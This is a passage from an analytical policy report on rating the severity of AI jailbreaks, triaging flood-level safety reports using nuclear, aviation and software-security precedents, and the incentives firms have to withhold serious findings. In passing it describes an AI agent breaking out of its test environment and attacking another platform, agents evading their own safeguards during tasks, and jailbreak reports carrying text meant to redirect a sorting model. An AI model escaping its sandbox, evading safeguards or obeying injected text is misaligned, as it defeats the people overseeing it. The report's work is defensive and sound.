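The order is reversed because the methods serve different purposes. The cyber scales estimate how much one jailbreak adds to what attackers can do. 0DIN's formula measures how widely a technique works, which helps a channel's operators decide whom to warn. A warning about the secret jailbreak is urgent, but only for one developer. The public jailbreak affects all five vendors and could still be dangerous outside cybersecurity, which the cyber scales don't cover.

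### The criticisms of CVSS

All three methods follow the example of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave companies and governments a common way to describe severity, but many organizations also used the scores to decide which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that this worked badly because CVSS measures a flaw's theoretical severity. The score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected system, or how important that system is.

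The article cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to the article, companies that use it can get the same protection with an eighth of the work, so one that would have fixed 800 flaws under CVSS could fix about 100. In its rules for federal agencies, CISA has replaced CVSS with a method that takes more account of circumstances.

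Some of this criticism applies less to the jailbreak scales, since half of their axes concern how easily attackers can find and use a jailbreak. But none of those axes measures whether anyone is using it. Anthropic does consider current use in its plans, and has promised to begin mitigation immediately once it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one attackers are using to cripple power grids. A report could include any evidence of use next to the rating, so that recipients who had no part in that decision can see it.

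The scales also don't account for where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. According to Business Standard, Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access, rather than by the technique alone. The developers who rate a jailbreak can't know every customer's circumstances, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most organizations never adjusted their CVSS scores.

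### Whether raters would agree

A common scale is useful only if different people give the same jailbreak roughly the same rating. Anthropic's draft reports no test of this, and the FMF still plans to try version 1.0 on different jailbreaks. A good test would have several developers and a government laboratory rate the same 20 jailbreaks without consulting one another.

The stop at zero could make disagreements worse. Suppose a jailbreak is public, easy to use and effective in many kinds of attack. One rater thinks it gives attackers nothing new, scores the gain as 0 and stops at CJS-0. Another thinks it helps slightly, scores the gain as 1 and then adds high scores on the other three axes. That one-point difference could move the final rating by several levels. The FMF's ceiling should reduce this problem, because it limits how high the final rating can go when the gain is 1.

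A capability gain of zero may also reflect which tasks the finder tried. If a researcher tests a jailbreak only on easy tasks, other models can probably do them too. The same jailbreak might unlock much harder tasks, but Anthropic's raters would stop before scoring its breadth. The raters should therefore try the jailbreak on some tasks that only the newest model can do before they settle on a zero. If the administration feared that Fable 5's safeguards had a larger hole than Amazon's report showed, such tests would have addressed that fear more directly than tests of other models.

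0DIN's method probably produces more consistent ratings because software checks each answer for expected content. Consistency matters to 0DIN because it scores hundreds of submissions a month. But consistent ratings can still misjudge severity, because an answer that contains all the expected content may give an attacker no new ability.

### Who sets the moving baseline

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) both measure capability gain against what attackers can already do, so someone has to decide which tools count as available. Anthropic's list includes scanners, public attack tools and other widely available models. The FMF also counts tools sold on the black market. The choice can change a rating, since a tool that only a rich criminal group can buy is unavailable to most attackers. The FMF's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline for its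 members' own safety frameworks an open question.

A moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in danger. Suppose each of six successive model releases lets a jailbreaker do 20% more than was possible before. Each jailbreak might get a low score for capability gain, yet together they would almost triple what attackers can do (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). Raters could avoid this by also comparing each jailbreak with a fixed reference, such as the tools available in January 2026.

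Poorly protected models also make jailbreaks of other companies' models look less serious. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reported hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest of four frontier models and none in the two strongest. If raters consider what attackers can already get from the weak models, a jailbreak of a strong model may add little. That rating accurately describes what attackers gain, but it rewards a developer for its competitors' poor safeguards.

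When judging what a jailbreak adds, raters should leave out anything that other models can do only because of the same jailbreak. Suppose one jailbreak unlocks a new and dangerous ability in five companies' models at once. Each company could conclude that its own model adds nothing because the other four can do the same. All five would then rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even though attackers can now do something they couldn't do before.

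Ratings also go out of date. A jailbreak that gives a large capability gain in June may give none by December if a freely available model catches up, and one with a discoverability of 0 may move to the top of that axis if someone posts it online. Each rating should include its date and the tools the raters used for comparison. Anthropic named the models it had tested against Amazon's finding, so anyone with access to them and to the report could repeat the comparison.

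### Whether a developer should rate its own flaw

The developer knows its model best and can usually test a jailbreak fastest, but it also has the most to lose from a high rating. Anthropic risked losing the use of its newest product, so outsiders had reason to doubt its claim that the jailbreak was minor, even if the claim was true.

The rule that judgement can only raise a rating gives some protection, because a developer can't calculate a high level and then lower it. But the developer also uses judgement to score the axes, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. In other cases, the rule may push ratings too high. If raters make mistakes in both directions but are allowed to correct only the ratings that are too low, the average rating will be too high, and "critical" will gradually mean less.

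The other parties in June also had their own interests. Axios described a long-running conflict between the administration and Anthropic over how the government could use Anthropic's models. Amazon develops frontier models and invests in Anthropic. Its investment gave it a reason not to exaggerate, which makes its warning somewhat more credible.

CNAS proposes that two federal bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models across the industry and rate their severity. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the government might face political pressure. Resilient Cyber prefers an independent standards body such as OWASP, a software security organization that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project,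 so he isn't neutral either.

As a practical compromise, the developer could issue a provisional rating immediately, and an outside laboratory could repeat the capability test whenever a credible reporter disagrees with the rating. The laboratory should also check a random sample of the jailbreaks rated zero. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of "significant" jailbreaks, so if it alone decides which ones are significant, a mistakenly low rating could prevent the government from being warned at all.

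### Whether adding the scores makes sense

Adding scores can be reasonable if each point multiplies the risk by the same factor. Suppose every point doubles the risk. A jailbreak with 3 points for capability gain and 2 for discoverability then has 2³ × 2² = 2⁵ = 32 times the risk of one with no points. This interpretation fits Anthropic's description of its levels as exponential.

Capability gain needs a special rule because zero points multiply the risk by 1 under this arithmetic, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing could still get a high total from the other axes. It makes sense to stop scoring when capability gain is zero, but not when discoverability is zero, since another attacker may independently find a jailbreak that nobody has made public.

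Adding the scores makes a point worth the same on every axis. On the FMF's scale, a jailbreak with 6 points for severity and none for likelihood has the same sum as one with 3 points for each. A well-funded government hacking team might be able to use the first, while ordinary criminals would find the second more useful. The floor may keep the first from ranking too low, but a recipient still needs both subtotals to know which attackers to worry about.

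Some axes may also count the same property twice. A jailbreak that works with one simple prompt is both easy to use and easy to discover by accident. If that simplicity adds 2 points on each of these two axes and every point doubles the risk, the rated risk rises sixteenfold, though perhaps only part of that increase is real. Once developers have rated a few hundred jailbreaks, they could check for this by seeing how often the two scores rise together.

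### Biology and loss of control

Anthropic's and the FMF's scales cover only cyberattacks. 0DIN's test subjects include a nerve agent, anthrax, illegal drugs and copying text from a Harry Potter book. Its formula weights all subjects equally when it calculates how far a jailbreak can be redirected, so getting a model to help with anthrax adds no more to that part of the score than getting it to copy text from the book.

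Capability gain would also apply to biology, but it would be much harder to measure. Anthropic could have eight other models write the same exploit and test whether the code worked. A rater can't safely test whether instructions for a biological weapon work, and even asking experts to compare several models' answers creates documents that could do harm. Ease of weaponization would also need a new definition, because Anthropic's mainly measures how much skill someone needs to prompt the model. An attacker with a biological recipe would still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work.

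Anthropic handles some jailbreaks outside its cyber scale through a separate reward program. The program seeks universal jailbreaks, which reliably get a model to break its rules whatever the request, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Universality corresponds to breadth on the CJS scale. Breadth may be a poor guide to severity in biology, since a jailbreak that answered only one question could be catastrophic if an attacker couldn't otherwise answer it.

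Loss of control fits even less well, because there may be no attacker. If an AI agent evades its own safeguards while carrying out an ordinary task, nobody has discovered or weaponized anything, so half of the axes don't apply. CNAS suggests an axis called depth that could help. It records whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task that an agent carries out alone. A scale for agent incidents could start with depth and add which systems the agent had access to, whether people could undo its actions and how long they took to notice.

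## Sorting reports when there are more than people can read

Nobody can rate a report's severity without reading it, but a busy channel may receive more reports than its staff can read closely. Its operators therefore need triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and importance before anyone studies them fully. Nuclear and aviation safety bodies have done this for decades, and software security teams now have to do it for the many flaws that AI finds.

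### The steps of triage

Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak that gets a widely used model to help with attacks on power companies. The channel's staff would take the report through six steps.

| Step | What the staff do | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Number and date the report, and confirm that it arrived | Nobody can tell whether a report is waiting, finished or lost |
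| Remove duplicates | Link it to earlier reports of the same jailbreak | Several engineers investigate one problem |
| Validate | Check the claim, for instance by trying the jailbreak | Engineers work on problems that don't exist |
| Rate | Judge how severe and urgent it is | A dangerous report waits behind trivial ones that came earlier |
| Route | Give it to one named person with the authority to act | Everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with it |
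| Report back | Tell the sender what happened | The sender reports it again, or stops reporting |

Removing duplicates before validation saves experts a lot of time. If 600 reports a week describe 200 distinct problems and validating a report takes two hours, validating every report takes 1,200 hours, the work of 30 full-time engineers. Validating one report per problem takes 400 hours, the work of 10 engineers. If comparing a report with earlier ones takes two minutes, removing the duplicates takes only 20 hours.

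Staff should link duplicates rather than delete them, since a second report may confirm the first or add a detail that makes the problem worse. They need to rate reports roughly before validating any, so that they check the most alarming claims first. Precursors often can't be validated, so they belong on the slower route where analysts store and compare weak reports.

### The warnings before Three Mile Island

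On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system. They concluded that the reactor had enough water, so they interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more.

They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The plant was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

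The reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), and the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigated. Several people saw the danger. Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, encouraged a colleague named Kelly to write a memo about the danger in November 1977, according to Dunn's deposition in the NRC archive. In February 1978 Dunn sent B&W's licensing manager his own memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), which described a "serious concern" that operators might stop the emergency water too early.

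In January 1978, an NRC official had pointed out that such a mistake was likely. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, also analyzed the problem and sent his work to B&W and the NRC. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that none of this led B&W or the NRC to tell other plants what their operators should do.

On March 28, 1979, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. For the first 20 minutes, events at the two plants were almost identical, according to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977. But at Three Mile Island the leak lasted more than two hours. The operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the reactor core was severely damaged. The commission concluded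 that leaving the flow alone would have prevented the damage to the core.

The operators also had too many warnings to sort. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The firm that designed the plant had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem.

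The warnings of 1977 and 1978 seem to have failed at the routing step, because nobody at B&W or the NRC took responsibility for deciding whether to alert the other plants. Volume doesn't explain why the warnings went no further, since experts had read and understood them.

That decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. Investigators searched for warnings that matched the accident, and the commission's findings don't show how many other memos expressed as much concern about problems that never hurt anyone. Sending every such memo to every plant could have led staff to overlook the useful ones.

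### How the nuclear industry began to screen events

After the accident, the NRC required each plant to give its staff lessons from other plants. It also required plants to keep unimportant information from reaching staff "in such volume that it would obscure priority information." Each power company working alone would have had to screen thousands of reports a year to meet both requirements.

The US nuclear industry set up central screening of event reports. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident, described the program in *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN)* (1982). By then, US plants were filing about 5,000 event reports a year, up from 900 in 1973, partly because the rules had become stricter. Plants sent copies directly to INPO, so it didn't have to wait for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission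 to process them.

An experienced reviewer compared each event with a list of criteria and marked it significant, conditionally significant or not significant. A conditional mark came with a specific question for the reviewer to settle, such as whether a design fault was an obvious defect in the hardware. If the first reviewer marked an event not significant, a second reviewer read it independently, and INPO closed the file only if both agreed.

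INPO estimated that 3–4% of events went on to detailed analysis, which would be 150 to 200 a year. If the analysis led to recommendations, INPO sent the plants a short report marked red for immediate attention, yellow for prompt attention or green for normal attention. Each power company named a contact to receive these reports, and INPO later checked what the company had done about them.

Davis-Besse would probably have met several of INPO's criteria, including two that let reviewers pick out events that did no harm. One covered events that could have been a greater threat under different plant conditions, and Davis-Besse was running at 9% power. The other covered errors caused by a fundamental misunderstanding of how the plant behaves.

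INPO also kept the reports it rejected. Its reviewers could search them for events that mattered only because they kept recurring, and twice a year INPO summarized trends across all events.

The NRC's *Use of INPO See-in Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982) endorsed the arrangement because it spared each company from needing a large screening staff, but stressed that companies still had to act on the results themselves. Central screening works well for nuclear plants because many share the same designs, so one expert's judgement is useful to many plants. AI developers may have less in common, and a central reviewer may not know how a particular company's safeguards work.

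INPO's document describes how the program was meant to run but doesn't report how often both reviewers dismissed something serious. If each reviewer misses 10% of serious events and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of them. But two engineers with similar training and the same checklist will tend to overlook the same things, so the share missed by both would be higher.

### How NASA handles 100,000 aviation reports a year

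A failure similar to Davis-Besse happened in aviation. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

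NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report incidents confidentially. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event into one record and choose which records need fuller analysis. They may phone the reporter to clarify something before they remove all identifying details. NASA keeps a broad category for every report, including those that nobody analyzes further.

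An analyst can issue an alert when a report describes a hazard that some organization could correct, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure. Alerts about urgent hazards go out as Alert Bulletins, and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices. NASA has no power to correct the hazards, and according to *ASRS Database Online* it doesn't verify the reports. It leaves both tasks to the authorities that receive the alert.

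One notice reported that a flight chart showed a different holding pattern from the one on controllers' charts. The FAA confirmed the error and scheduled a correction. Another notice, about taxi instructions at Charlotte airport, turned out to describe a controller's mistake. Recipients can easily check reports like these, so NASA loses little by not validating them first. An AI channel could likewise skip validation for jailbreaks that are easy to test, but not for claims about biological weapons.

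NASA issues few alerts relative to the reports it receives. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

NASA's totals also show that the number of alerts doesn't simply follow the number of reports.

| Period | Reports a year | Alerts a year |
|---|---|---|
| April 1976 to December 2013 | about 30,000 | about 156 |
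| 2014 to 2023 | about 93,000 | about 156 |
| January 2024 to April 2026 | over 100,000 | over 300 |

Reports tripled between the first two periods while alerts stayed level. The extra reports may have described hazards that NASA already knew about, or the analysts may have had time to prepare only a limited number of alerts. The later doubling of alerts makes a fixed limit less likely, unless NASA changed its staffing or methods. These figures are averages calculated from NASA's running totals, and NASA doesn't explain them.

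Most reports never lead to an alert, but many are useful for research. NASA publishes selected reports in a database, and by April 2026 people had searched it more than 420,000 times. When a government agency has an urgent question, NASA can analyze the relevant reports within two to ten business days. Since 2007, it has also studied encounters with turbulence behind other aircraft, using reports that would mean little on their own.

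All this is fairly cheap. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year and put the cost of the contract at roughly $3 million, or about $24 a report. It expected about 85% of the reports to come electronically from airlines that had already collected them.

### How software security ranks flaws

NASA's analysts look for hazards that somebody can correct. Almost every software flaw can be corrected, so security teams need another way to decide which to fix first. They commonly use three methods, each of which measures something different.

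| Method | Question | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog | Have attackers used this flaw? | Flaws that attackers will use next |
| EPSS | How likely are attackers to use it in the next 30 days? | How much damage that would do to a particular organization |
| SSVC | What should this organization do about it? | Needs someone who knows the organization's systems |

CISA maintains the catalog and sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to deal with each flaw. On October 13, 2026, it added a flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets staff reach their employer's network from outside, and gave agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*.

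Attackers had combined that flaw with others. The security company Volexity had publicly described one of the others by October 13, but Ivanti had no fix for it yet and CISA left it out. On October 30, CISA added two more flaws from the same attacks, as Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reported. Agencies had three days to deal with one and two weeks for the other. CISA also ordered agencies to look for signs of a break-in, because a fix doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

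The catalog is easy to use because every entry comes with evidence of an attack and a deadline, but it can't protect the first victims. The Ivanti case also shows a weakness in rating problems one at a time, because several flaws together can let an attacker do far more than any one of them would alone. Anthropic's draft scale already allows for this when raters judge jailbreaks.

EPSS, the exploit-probability score, can flag a flaw before anyone exploits it. But an unlikely attack that would do enormous damage may deserve attention before a likely one that would do little.

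SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) is a decision tree for choosing how urgently to fix a software flaw. In CISA's version, a team asks whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much harm would follow for essential services and the public. The answers lead to one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible with senior managers involved. Two organizations can reach different decisions about the same flaw if one runs a hospital on the affected software and the other runs a test server.

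An AI channel could keep a catalog of jailbreaks that attackers have used, since developers can look for misuse in their own records. A decision tree would also be feasible, because members would only have to agree on the questions. A score like EPSS would take longer, because it requires training a model on many recorded attacks.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government is now trying to sort AI-found software flaws on a national scale. Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. The White House announced the result, Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation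 Platform Takes Flight* (2026) lists three tasks:

- coordinating searches for flaws, so that participants don't duplicate one another's work
- finding flaws and validating them
- deciding which fixes are most urgent and distributing them

Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage the clearinghouse. According to Mondaq, CISA uses it to take in AI-generated reports, validate them and remove duplicates. CISA then discloses the flaws through the platform it already used to coordinate with software makers. Researchers who find a flaw by traditional means still report it on that platform, and companies under attack still use the existing incident channels.

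Since September, CISA has used a new version of that platform, which is supposed to improve triage and provide more data on how cases progress, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026).

The White House (2026) promised to receive and patch flaws at an unprecedented speed and scale. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving information and prioritizing patches. But there are no public figures yet on how many flaws the clearinghouse has validated, how many duplicates it has removed or how many fixes have followed.

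Jay Gazlay, who was running vulnerability management at CISA, gave the most recent account at a conference on October 28. Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the submissions first, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Gazlay argued that organizations could safely ignore most flaws and should focus on internet-connected systems and flaws that attackers have demonstrably exploited. He said he needed to see proof before telling anyone to act.

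Validating 200,000 cases a year at one hour each would take more than 100 full-time staff. Software makers would also need enough people to fix the real flaws, as curl's experience shows.

GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out that companies also have to be willing to send what they find. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, objected to Treasury's role. He told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given the job to CISA, which the administration then weakened. Shared management may bring more resources, but it also makes it harder for senders to know who is responsible for handling their reports.

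### Language models as sorters

Gold Eagle's operators have little choice but to use AI for the first sort, given the volume they expect. Attackers' speed is another reason to use it. John Harmon of the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that, in his company's research, attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. He recommends using AI for triage and having people make the critical decisions, though Elastic sells security software and so benefits from that advice.

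Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that leaders of three information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) were more cautious at a conference. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality center worried that automated sharing would produce noise and make members lose trust in the centers. She also feared that AI analysis would break the chain of custody, the record of where information came from and who has handled it. Analysts can't tell whether two warnings are independent unless they can trace each one to its evidence.

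The health sector's information-sharing center was looking into narrower uses of AI, such as distributing alerts faster and collecting public information for daily reports. Denise Anderson, who leads the center, said this removed much of the noise from the work. Errors in these tasks do limited damage because the model isn't used to decide which members' warnings to reject.

None of the three gave an error rate, and no public test seems to measure how often a language model wrongly dismisses a serious AI threat report. The false alarms in curl's AI scans are a poor guide to that rate, because finding flaws is a different task from sorting other people's reports.

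A good average could also hide a model's most dangerous errors. Suppose a channel receives 100 serious reports in a year, of which 95 resemble earlier ones and 5 describe something new. If a model catches 95% of the familiar reports but only 30% of the new ones, it catches about 92 of the 100 overall but misses 3 or 4 of the 5 that people most needed to see.

A model that sorts reports can rank a serious one too low because it learns what a serious report looks like from past decisions. A report of a new kind of agent behavior may resemble a routine software fault more than any known attack. Human reviewers make the same mistake, but a channel with several reviewers gets several different judgements, whereas a single model will tend to repeat the mistake on every similar report.

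Senders can also influence the model. People who learn which words get a report ranked high will use them, just as curl's reporters labelled everything critical. Jailbreak reports may also contain text written to make a model ignore its instructions. Staff should therefore not let the sorting model send messages or delete reports, so that a manipulated rating can't do much harm by itself.

Confidentiality matters as well. When NASA asked for public comments on its reporting systems in 2025, one person suggested using language models to summarize reports. Another warned that automated processing would harm safety if it couldn't guarantee anonymity. NASA replied that it was considering better processing methods, if resources allowed.

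### Checking what the sorter rejects

Reading a random sample of rejected reports is the simplest safeguard, though it works slowly when serious reports are rare. If 10 of 10,000 rejected reports are serious and staff read a random 300 of the 10,000, they have about a 26% chance of finding at least one serious report. If they repeat this every month for a year, the chance rises to about 97%. Sampling can therefore show that the sorter is rejecting serious reports, but staff will still miss most of them.

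When staff read a sample of 300 rejected reports and find nothing serious, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the rejected reports are serious. This is only mildly reassuring, because if 10,000 reports were rejected, almost 100 of them could still be serious.

Staff can estimate the sorter's miss rate faster by planting test reports. Suppose they add 20 invented serious reports a month and the sorter rejects 2. The estimated miss rate is 10%, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%. The same results every month for a year would narrow the range to about 6% to 15%. Someone who didn't build the sorter should write the test reports, which should include unfamiliar dangers. Staff must remove every test report before it reaches a recipient who might act on it.

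Whatever rating the model gives, a person should read any credible claim of a possible mass-casualty attack, any report unlike those the model has processed before, and any report that two models rate very differently. A sender who disagrees with a rejection could ask for one human review, with a limit on requests so that appeals don't become another overloaded channel.

INPO required two reviewers to reject a report but only one to send it for further study. An AI channel could apply the same rule by letting a model escalate a report on its own but requiring a person's agreement to close one. With hundreds of thousands of reports, people couldn't review every rejection, so the channel would have to limit the rule to the categories with the largest possible losses.

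### Measuring a channel's health

The number of reports a channel receives reveals little about whether it works. Four other measures are more informative, although each can mislead.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share acted on | Reports that led to a fix, a test or a warning, divided by all reports | Rejecting uncertain reports raises it |
| Time to first action | Time from the sender's report to the first step that reduces the danger | An average can hide a few long delays |
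| Share of duplicates | Reports of problems already on file, divided by all reports | Some duplicates are independent confirmation |
| Serious events missed | Serious incidents that an earlier report described but nobody acted on | Such events are few, and staff learn of them only afterwards |

Suppose a channel receives 400 reports a month and its members act on 60 of them, or 15%. Its operators then tighten the rules, and members act on 40 of the 100 reports that still arrive. The share rises to 40%, but members act on 20 fewer reports a month. Operators should publish the number of reports acted on next to the share.

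When operators measure time to first action, they shouldn't count automatic acknowledgements, since these reduce no danger. They should also report the figures separately for each severity level and include the slowest case in each. If members act on nine minor reports in a day each and on one critical report after 60 days, the overall median is one day, which hides the delay on the critical report.

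A rise in duplicate reports often means that senders don't know what the channel already has. Operators could then publish a list of known problems, or a restricted version if the details are hazardous. If the duplicates come from testers who found the same jailbreak independently, the rise suggests that attackers may find it too.

Missed events are the most important thing to measure and the hardest to count. After every serious incident, someone should search the channel's records for earlier reports of the same problem. If there are none, potential senders either didn't notice the problem or didn't report it. If the sorter ranked an early report low, its criteria need to change. If people understood the report and nobody acted, as happened before Three Mile Island, the channel needs a clearer owner for such reports, and a better sorter wouldn't help. Operators could do the same search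 after near misses, which are more common and can reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt.

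## Why firms withhold the reports that matter most

When nobody reported a problem before a serious incident, a company may have known about it and kept quiet. Trivial reports carry almost no legal or commercial risk, but a valuable one may reveal the company's own failure, a trade secret or a hazardous ability of its model. Any of these can lead to lost customers, a lawsuit or a fine.

### The selection problem

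Suppose six developers each make 100 findings a year, 95 minor and 5 serious. Sharing any finding earns its developer goodwill worth 2. The developer loses 1 by writing up a minor finding and 30 by sharing a serious one, counting lawyers, embarrassment and the chance that customers hear of it. But each serious finding shared saves the other five developers 200 in total.

Each developer shares a finding only if its own benefit from sharing exceeds its own cost, so all six share their minor findings and withhold the serious ones. The channel looks busy, with 570 reports a year, but it carries none of the 30 serious findings. Sharing those would have cost their developers 900 in total and saved the others 6,000.

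Withholding creates a selection problem because the reports that arrive are not a fair sample of what senders know. Better triage can't correct this, since staff can only sort what they receive. A year without reports of dangerous capabilities is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that nobody found any or that everyone who did kept quiet.

In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. CNA reported that OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The delays don't prove concealment, since some companies may not have detected the breakouts on their own or may have needed time to investigate. But such delays are what one would expect if companies think reporting their own failures will hurt them.

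The Frontier Model Forum hasn't said how many of the jailbreaks its members shared were of their own models. A company risks much less by reporting a weakness in a competitor's model than by reporting one in its own.

### What economic models predict

In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled how two firms share security information. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and if the firms share information, part of what one spends also protects the other. Firms that share spend less but can still end up better protected. Without an added incentive, however, each firm tries to use the other's information while withholding its own, so both share too little and underinvest in security.

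An invented example shows why. Suppose a firm's expected loss from attacks is

100 / (1 + z),

where z is its own security spending plus any of the other firm's spending from which it learns. A firm on its own does best to spend 9, which leaves an expected loss of 10 and a total cost of 19. If both firms share everything, they can spend 4.5 each for the same protection, and each firm's total cost falls to 14.5. But if only B shares, A can spend nothing and rely on what B has learned.

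| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 14.5 each | A pays 19, B pays 10 |
| A withholds | A pays 10, B pays 19 | 19 each |

Firm A never gains by sharing, whatever firm B does, so if sharing costs anything, A does better to withhold. B is in the same position, so both withhold and end up paying 19.

Sharing can be in a firm's interest if the firms deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose B stops sharing for good once A withholds. A saves 4.5 in the first round and loses 4.5 in every later one, so it should share if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. But this only deters A if B notices the withholding. If A keeps sending minor findings, B may never suspect that A also has serious ones.

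Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose added competition for customers in a 2005 model. Two firms compete on price and choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share. Better security attracts customers, but information about a firm's breaches can leak and drive them away. Sharing and investment reinforce each other in this model, so when one firm does more of either, the other has reason to do more too. Sharing is also more valuable when the firms' products are close substitutes, and larger firms gain more from it.

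That is encouraging for frontier AI, where large companies sell similar products. But both models include only the amount of information a firm shares, with no distinction between a minor finding and an embarrassing one. They therefore can't represent a firm that shares a great deal but withholds what matters most.

### Antitrust law

Companies also have legal reasons to withhold reports. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, their statement focused on technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, rather than prices, output, customers or strategic plans.

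A jailbreak report fits that description well, but a report about a dangerous capability may not, because it can reveal what an unreleased model can do and whether its developer plans to delay the release. Competitors that know one another's release plans could coordinate them, which is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

In September 2026, antitrust enforcers responded to calls for an exemption that would let AI companies cooperate on safety. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning it could protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said companies don't need an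 exemption for legitimate safety work because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance for companies on when the federal agencies are likely to sue. Courts might find the guidance persuasive, but private parties and state governments could still bring their own cases.

The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacles to sharing "a myth." It argues that companies hold back because government clearinghouses don't give them timely, actionable information in return. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement partly supports the claim about legal obstacles, since six competitors have shared information under existing law. But experts and lawyers needed about a year to prepare it, which a smaller developer might not be able to afford. Antitrust law probably does more to make sharing slow and expensive than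 to prohibit it.

Some members of Congress want an explicit exemption. Latta, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed one in the House in June 2026. Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, proposed a similar one in the Senate the following month. Their bill would let companies exchange information about several AI security risks, including models that help people develop biological weapons and models that evade human control. It sets several conditions:

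- The companies must act in good faith, and no more than an insubstantial part of what they do may serve another purpose.
- A recipient must use the information for AI security and have internal controls that limit other uses.
- A company that claims the exemption in court has to prove that it met the good-faith and purpose tests.
- The exemption for sharing does not permit companies to fix prices, divide up a market or exchange price or cost information.

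The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model if they first notify the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction. Such an agreement is a much bigger step than sharing a warning because it directly limits what customers can buy.

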